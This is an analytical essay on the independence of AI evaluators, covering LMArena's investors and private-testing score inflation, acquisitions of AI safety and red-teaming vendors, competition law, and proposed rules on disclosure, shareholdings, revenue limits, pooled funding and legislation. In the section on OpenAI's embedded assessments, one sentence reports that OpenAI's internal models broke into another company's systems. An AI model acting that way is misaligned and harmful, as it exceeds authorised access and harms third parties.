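Two of LMArena's investors also own shares in developers whose models it ranks. Andreessen Horowitz, which led LMArena's $100 million seed round in May 2025 with the University of California's investment office, holds shares in OpenAI and xAI. Lightspeed, which joined the round, had led Anthropic's $3.5 billion Series E two months earlier. Both firms therefore have a financial interest in how those developers' models rank.

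*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published the month before that seed round, reported that LMArena let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, even if every vote is honest. If 27 versions are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that submits only one version does not get this advantage. The inflation shrinks if LMArena keeps collecting votes after release and gives them enough weight, because those votes played no part in choosing the version.

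Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data from LMArena's contests and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7 percent. Developers can use this data to learn what LMArena's users ask and which answers they like. In one experiment, training a model on more of it roughly doubled the model's win rate on a related test.

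LMArena replied that its rules on private testing were public and open to every developer. It argued that it had not treated a company unfairly if another chose to submit more versions. It also disputed some of the study's figures, including the share of public-weight models, and said the simulations exaggerated the benefit of private testing.

The reply defends the fairness of the offer better than the accuracy of the scores. An offer open to everyone can still produce misleading scores if only some companies know about it or can afford to use it. Several of the critics had an interest too, because they worked at Cohere, whose models LMArena ranks. But readers could check much of their argument about selection with simple statistics, without trusting Cohere.

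None of this shows that investors influenced the ranking. The study's data ended before the seed round, and the clearest example of private testing involved Meta, which is not a known shareholder of LMArena. A simpler explanation for the unequal access is that large developers release many models and users want to try them. Andreessen Horowitz and Google's data-science platform, Kaggle, had already supported the project with grants or donations, but access would probably have been unequal without that support.

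It is therefore still unclear whether, since May 2025, LMArena has favored developers that share an investor with it. Researchers could compare its treatment of those developers and others before and after the funding round. They would need to know how many private tests each developer ran and how often LMArena showed its models to users. They would also have to account for revenue, because LMArena began selling evaluations to developers later in 2025. If OpenAI's models started to appear more often, either a shared investor or a new contract could explain the change.

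### When a larger company buys the vendor

A company that acquires a vendor decides what the vendor sells and to whom, whereas a minority investor can only influence it. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes a popular tool that attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. Companies use the tool on models from many developers, including OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents in businesses.

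The companies said that Promptfoo's open-source project would continue and that existing customers would keep their support. The open-source promise is easier to rely on, because anyone can copy the published code and keep developing it if OpenAI stops. Paying customers have less protection. They can leave if the service gets worse, but a bank that used Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now gets its test from OpenAI.

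Other deals gave customers no such choice. In August 2025, Anthropic hired the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop, which helped companies evaluate and monitor their AI applications. Humanloop closed its product the following month. That December, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose software lets researchers track models during training, and Neptune said it would stop serving outside customers within a few months. Both companies supplied tools that other AI teams depended on, though neither judged models for the public.

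Developers have considered other purchases of this kind. OpenAI was in early talks in October 2026 to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes weaknesses in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. In May, The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks to pay at least $300 million for Stainless, which makes developer tools and supplied OpenAI. The Information noted that the deal could take a supplier away from Anthropic's main rival.

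A buyer may want a vendor's staff or product without intending to harm anyone, but its rivals still lose the service if it moves the whole team to its own projects. The loss is worst where few people have the relevant skills, which is probably more true of interpretability than of chatbot filters.

Large security companies have bought far more AI security startups than developers have. The table lists seven prominent purchases from August 2024 to November 2025.

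| Startup | What it sold | Buyer | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Model testing and filters | Cisco | Aug 2024 |
| Protect AI | Model scanning, red-teaming and monitoring | Palo Alto Networks | Apr 2025 |
| Prompt Security | Monitoring of employees' AI use | SentinelOne | Aug 2025 |
| CalypsoAI | Red-teaming and filters | F5 | Sep 2025 |
| Lakera | Filters and red-teaming | Check Point | Sep 2025 |
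| Pangea | Filters for AI applications | CrowdStrike | Sep 2025 |
| SPLX | Red-teaming | Zscaler | Nov 2025 |

None of these buyers competes with OpenAI or Anthropic in training frontier models. A developer that used Lakera therefore has less reason to worry about Check Point than it would about Google, and a startup with a large parent is less likely to run out of money. In their announcements, the buyers mostly promised to add the startup's technology to their own security platforms. That helps customers who already use the buyer's platform, but those who use a competing one may have to buy more from the new owner or switch.

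These purchases also turn some of a vendor's shareholders into its competitors. SentinelOne owns Prompt Security and, if press reports are right, holds shares in Alice, which also sells tools for checking AI systems in use. Alice's success could raise the value of SentinelOne's shares in it but take sales from Prompt Security. If SentinelOne received Alice's customer list along with the shares, it would know which companies to approach, though there is no public evidence that it received the list.

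### The view from competition law

Competition authorities have considered both harms, though mostly for larger companies. In the January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, FTC staff raised concerns that these partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for the developer to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that its competitors can't get.

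All three could apply to a safety vendor. A developer that invested in an interpretability startup might take up most of the startup's researchers' time, integrate the startup's software so deeply into its own systems that the startup could hardly serve anyone else, or learn what the developer's rivals had asked for. The FTC report did not find that any of the partnerships had broken the law, but staff considered access to information a serious concern even when the investor held only a minority stake.

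American antitrust law can apply to minority stakes. The 2023 merger guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department cover partial ownership that gives an investor influence over a competitor or access to its sensitive information. They also cover purchases that let a company limit its rivals' access to something they need to compete. A developer's purchase of the only good supplier of a safety test could qualify, especially if a law required its rivals to pass the test.

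To stop such a deal, an authority would have to show that it was likely to harm competition substantially. That would be hard to show for Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, because half a percent gives little influence and Goodfire's customers can do some interpretability work themselves. It would be easier to show if a developer bought a vendor outright, stopped it from serving the developer's rivals and left them with no comparable supplier.

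Many deals also do not trigger automatic review. Companies generally have to notify the authorities before buying voting shares worth more than a set threshold, which was about $130 million in 2026. Most stakes in safety vendors are well below that. Meta's purchase of Scale shares was more than a hundred times the threshold, but the shares had no votes, and Data Phoenix noted that the purchase therefore did not qualify for the usual review. Regulators could still have investigated if they suspected that Meta had designed the deal to avoid review or that it would harm competition.

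Competition law also protects competition among assessors rather than their independence. If one of ten similar testing firms sold itself to a developer, the other nine could keep prices low and serve any customers the buyer turned away. The authorities would have little reason to object, even if the acquired firm kept publishing reports on its new owner's models.

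## Rules that could limit the conflicts

Competition law won't keep assessors independent, so their independence has to be protected by their own policies, their contracts with developers, industry standards and new laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) contains one of the most detailed sets of proposals. It calls for outside auditors to check developers' safety and security using confidential records. Some contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the practical problems well but have some reason to prefer rules their employers can meet.

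### Disclosure

Disclosure rules can require assessors to publish any tie, including shares, fees, grants and free computing, so that readers can decide how far to trust the findings. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. They also think publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays the auditor directly.

Disclosing a financial tie doesn't remove it, and a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore suggests that disclosure can make advice worse. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The advisers paid for high guesses suggested higher values, and they exaggerated even more when the guessers knew how they were paid. The guessers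 discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their guesses were worse and the advisers earned more than they did without disclosure.

Disclosing conflicts of interest could also leave readers of AI evaluations worse informed. Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 60 out of 100, and an assessor with an undisclosed conflict gives it 65. If disclosing the conflict makes the assessor feel free to give it 75, a reader who subtracts 8 points to correct for bias ends up with 67, which is further from 60 than the original 65.

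Cain and colleagues thought that advisers might feel free to exaggerate once people had been warned, or might exaggerate because they expected people to discount their advice. Both could apply to an AI assessor. But the advisers in the experiment had no professional reputation to lose, while an AI assessor has to expect other researchers to repeat its tests sometimes. Disclosure can also prevent ties, because an assessor may turn down an investment that it would have to explain in every report. The experiment therefore suggests that disclosure should be combined with other rules, though it is weak grounds for keeping ties secret.

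Vague disclosure achieves little. An assessor that writes "We have received industry funding" could be getting 1 percent of its revenue from a developer, or 60 percent. Readers need the assessor's report itself to state the size of the tie, any rights that come with it and when it ends.

### Limits on shareholdings

A ban on holding shares removes a financial interest that disclosure would leave in place. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors, who take responsibility for the whole audit, hold no direct shares in the developer they audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Others working on the audit could keep their shares but would have to disclose them.

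The paper stops short of a full ban because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. It estimates that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. If, for example, six people could run a particular test of biological risk well and four of them owned shares in the developer, a full ban would leave two, who might both be busy. The paper's rule would let all six contribute, but only the two without shares could lead.

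Under this compromise, whoever designs a test can still influence the result before the lead auditor sees it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. They reply that this could happen under any conflict rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. They also suggest giving people who have recently left a developer subcontracts limited to a very specific technical task. The same restriction would work well for shareholders, especially if a colleague without shares repeated the most important tests.

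The shortage of people without conflicts should become a weaker excuse as more people enter the field and more developers list their shares. Former staff of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice, as Barnes found with her OpenAI shares. Anthropic's former employees will find it easier now that the company has listed. But because of the listing, anyone with a stock index fund may soon own a little of Anthropic, and a rule that counted such holdings could disqualify almost everybody with a pension.

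These limits apply to what auditors own. They wouldn't stop a developer from buying shares in an audit firm. That would take a separate rule, like the American ban on clients investing in their auditors. Such a rule would be awkward for a tool vendor that starts publishing assessments years after taking a developer's money. The vendor could avoid the problem with an investment contract that lets it buy back the shares at a fair price before it assesses the investor. Buying out Anthropic's probable stake at the February 2026 valuation would have cost Goodfire about $5.5 million, less than 4 percent of the $150 million it raised that month. A poorer vendor would have to find another investor to take the shares.

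### Non-voting shares and information barriers

A developer that accepts non-voting shares gives up the power to choose directors but keeps its interest in the vendor's profits and any other rights it has negotiated. Google's reaction to Meta's non-voting stake in Scale AI suggests that giving up votes does little to reassure customers who fear a leak. Non-voting shares also do nothing to reduce a vendor's wish to please a shareholder that might fund the next round. They work best if the investor also gives up its vetoes and rights to information and consultation.

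An information barrier stops people who hold confidential information from passing it to colleagues who could exploit it. An investor can keep a vendor's documents within its investment team, and a vendor can assign separate staff to rival customers. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the researchers, supervising them and limiting what they can take off-site. These measures protect developers' secrets but don't protect the public from lenient findings.

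Outsiders also have trouble checking that a barrier exists. The FTC's staff could check a cloud company's claim about separate teams because they could legally demand internal documents, a power that a vendor's customers lack. A ten-person vendor may not be able to build a barrier if it has only one interpretability team to send to every customer.

### Limits on revenue from one client

Limiting the share of revenue an assessor can earn from any one customer addresses its fear of losing its largest customer. Brundage and colleagues report that the usual benchmark in other fields is 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. They doubt that either figure would work for frontier AI, because there are so few developers to audit.

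An assessor needs at least seven clients to meet a limit of 15 percent of revenue from any one client, and at least ten to meet a limit of 10 percent. If five frontier developers buy audits, they can supply at most 75 percent of an assessor's revenue under the 15 percent limit and 50 percent under the 10 percent limit, and the rest must come from other customers. An assessor that earns $6 million from one developer and $4 million from everyone else would have to increase that $4 million to $34 million to meet the 15 percent limit without giving up any of the developer's work.

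Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other work. A threshold of 30 percent would be easier to meet, but losing a client of that size could still force an assessor to lay off staff. But other work can create new conflicts. Kalkar and colleagues would bar assessors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, and Brundage and colleagues also want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting.

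A percentage limit also favours very large firms. Anthropic has partnered with the consulting company Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Audit fees from one developer would be a tiny share of Accenture's revenue because the company is so large, but it may still value the wider partnership enough to avoid a quarrel. A limit on fees does not address auditors' dependence on developers for access, because permission to examine a model has no price.

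### Waiting periods between jobs

Waiting periods address the conflicts that arise from loyalty to a former employer or the hope of a future job. Brundage and colleagues want them for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would allow narrow subcontracts.

A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed is less effective against job offers made during the assessment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator, Andy, who is assessing a company he founded with his sister. She offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus shares. Andy fears that an unflattering report would lose him the job and any future assessments, so he writes a favourable one. If Andy earned $200,000, a one-year wait would only delay a rise of $600,000 a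 year. Requiring evaluators to report job talks and leave the assessment as soon as those talks begin would address the problem more directly.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also voids most contracts that stop employees from taking another job. American audit rules offer a model for a rule that avoids this problem, because they penalise the accounting firm when an auditor moves to a client too soon and leave the employee free to take the job.

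### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. The first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, it forbids payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Kalkar and colleagues say that people should not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. That is stricter than the rule in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which would let shareholders do supporting work.

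The recusal rule covers an evaluator's stake in a developer. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 requires disclosure when a competitor owns the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. The AI Evaluator Forum was stricter about embedded assessments in September 2026. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that embedded organisations "should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies" or have other significant commercial business with them.

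"Owned" could mean owned outright, by majority or in any part. Anthropic probably holds less than half a percent of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. If any ownership by a developer is too much, Goodfire doesn't meet the forum's conditions. If only control counts, Goodfire meets the ownership condition, though the forum might still object to its business with OpenAI. A percentage in the text would settle how much ownership is too much.

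Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for not covering evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and for letting their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The gap on donors matters in this field because an evaluator could name the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter without mentioning Tallinn's Anthropic shares. But Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured", since METR, a forum member, has publicly disputed Anthropic's account of its own progress. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators, but this is true of any voluntary standard, because a developer can always decline to invite an evaluator back.

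### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessments

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November cover conflict disclosure, cool-off periods, publication, conversations with employees and disputes. Two of the four assessors have described their terms in some detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused.

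OpenAI, the company under assessment, must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It has a strong reason to reject somebody who owns Anthropic shares, but much less reason to reject somebody who owns OpenAI shares or hopes to work there. Transluce would have to look for those conflicts itself. Cool-off periods can have the same bias. Charnock and colleagues list them as one way to protect a developer's intellectual property, and a period designed for that purpose might stop an assessor from joining a rival but not from joining OpenAI.

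The limits on publication are more serious. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and may request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe most of what an embedded researcher learns. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, make it clearer that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

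Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's internal models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, so the restriction covers a kind of model that has already caused harm. Transluce gives its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes go to the same committee if Transluce's contact at OpenAI and OpenAI's executives can't resolve them. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the organisation that controls OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues would instead send disputes over access to a neutral arbitrator whose decision binds both sides.

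The attestation rule restricts when assessors can publish what employees tell them. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report if no other evidence exists.

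Critics focused on the assessors' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that this access was very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not approved in advance. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

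OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors can ask to speak to more employees, but they don't claim to have what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it has agreed with OpenAI to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by a team of six and treats the right to explain the project's limits publicly as essential.

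Mowshowitz seems right that the assessments are welcome, because nobody forced OpenAI to host them, but that they fall short of Altman's commitment. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer grant every request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and share that reason with the assessor. OpenAI has kept too much discretion by that standard. Even if Transluce satisfied every rule on shares or revenue, OpenAI would still decide what Transluce sees.

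### Assignment and payment by a third party

Under the auditee-pays model, the company chooses and pays its assessor. In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend a particular option, because evidence on how well each works is limited, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

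An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate assessment. But it cares only about losses that its policies cover. If a policy pays at most $50 million, a disaster that does $10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $50 million, so the insurer has little reason to pay for tests to distinguish the two.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a more detailed version of a pooled fund. A law would require developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance, scaled to the complexity of the work. A fund administrator would collect the fees, choose a qualified assessor for each job and pay it. Developers and assessors would have no role in running the fund, and a public body would approve its budget. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original assessor could veto.

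Parts of this system already exist elsewhere. American listed companies must pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about what users may post. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust.

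A small levy on developers would raise a large sum for assessors. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1 percent of it, the fund would receive $100 million a year, well above METR's recent commitments of about $71 million.

The evidence for a pooled fund is stronger than the evidence for disclosure. Central payment and random assignment were among the changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. A fund takes away the developer's power to reward leniency with more work, whereas disclosure leaves the assessor's incentive in place and readers have to correct for it. However, a fund is harder to set up because it needs a law and an administrator that developers can't influence. Random assignment also does little if only two assessors can do a particular test.

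Even a well-run fund would leave some ties between developers and assessors in place. A developer could still own shares in the assessor that the administrator picks, and the assessor's staff could still hope to work for the developer. Licensing could address some of these conflicts. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a separate body would license assessors, review their conflict controls, inspect a sample of their work and withdraw the licence after serious failures. Evaluators would also take proficiency tests, sometimes without knowing which of their cases were tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes putting accreditation and funding under one organisation. Kalkar and colleagues would instead keep the administrator's governance separate from the licensing body, so that the people who award contracts don't also decide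 who is qualified to receive them.

A demanding licence could keep out small assessors and leave the work to a few large firms. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small assessor use written procedures and conflict declarations to meet the requirement for quality controls, without hiring a compliance team.

### What current law requires

Lawmakers have started to require or encourage outside assessment of AI, but they have been vague about independence. The American entries in the table come from Kalkar and colleagues, and the European wording from Charnock and colleagues.

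| Measure | Status | What it does | Wording on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets assessors apply for official status; no developer has to use them | Applicants must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
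| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence for assessors | Licence holders must be independent of the AI industry |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Voluntary for developers | Commits signatories to outside evaluation of their riskiest models | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" |

Illinois comes closest to a rule on ownership. Its term "financially independent" could cover both shares and fees, but it sets no percentage. Before the first audits, someone will have to decide whether the term excludes an auditor that is 0.5 percent owned by a developer, or one that earns 60 percent of its revenue from a developer.

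California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor, and it has no rule on who may own the assessors they do use. A separate California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The register would be a natural place to disclose the auditors' shareholders and largest customers.

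Some measures could weaken assessors' incentives to be rigorous. Under a pilot scheme in Connecticut, companies that pass an assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which makes a lenient assessor more valuable to them. A discussion draft in the US Congress would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might persuade more firms to enter a risky new business, but it would also reduce the legal risk of careless work.

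The European code leaves the meaning of independence largely to later guidance. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop its AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The small pool of experts matters here too. Brundage and colleagues note that the duty to use outside evaluators depends on whether signatories can find qualified ones. If the AI Office defined independence so strictly that hardly anyone qualified, developers could say they had looked for an evaluator and found none.
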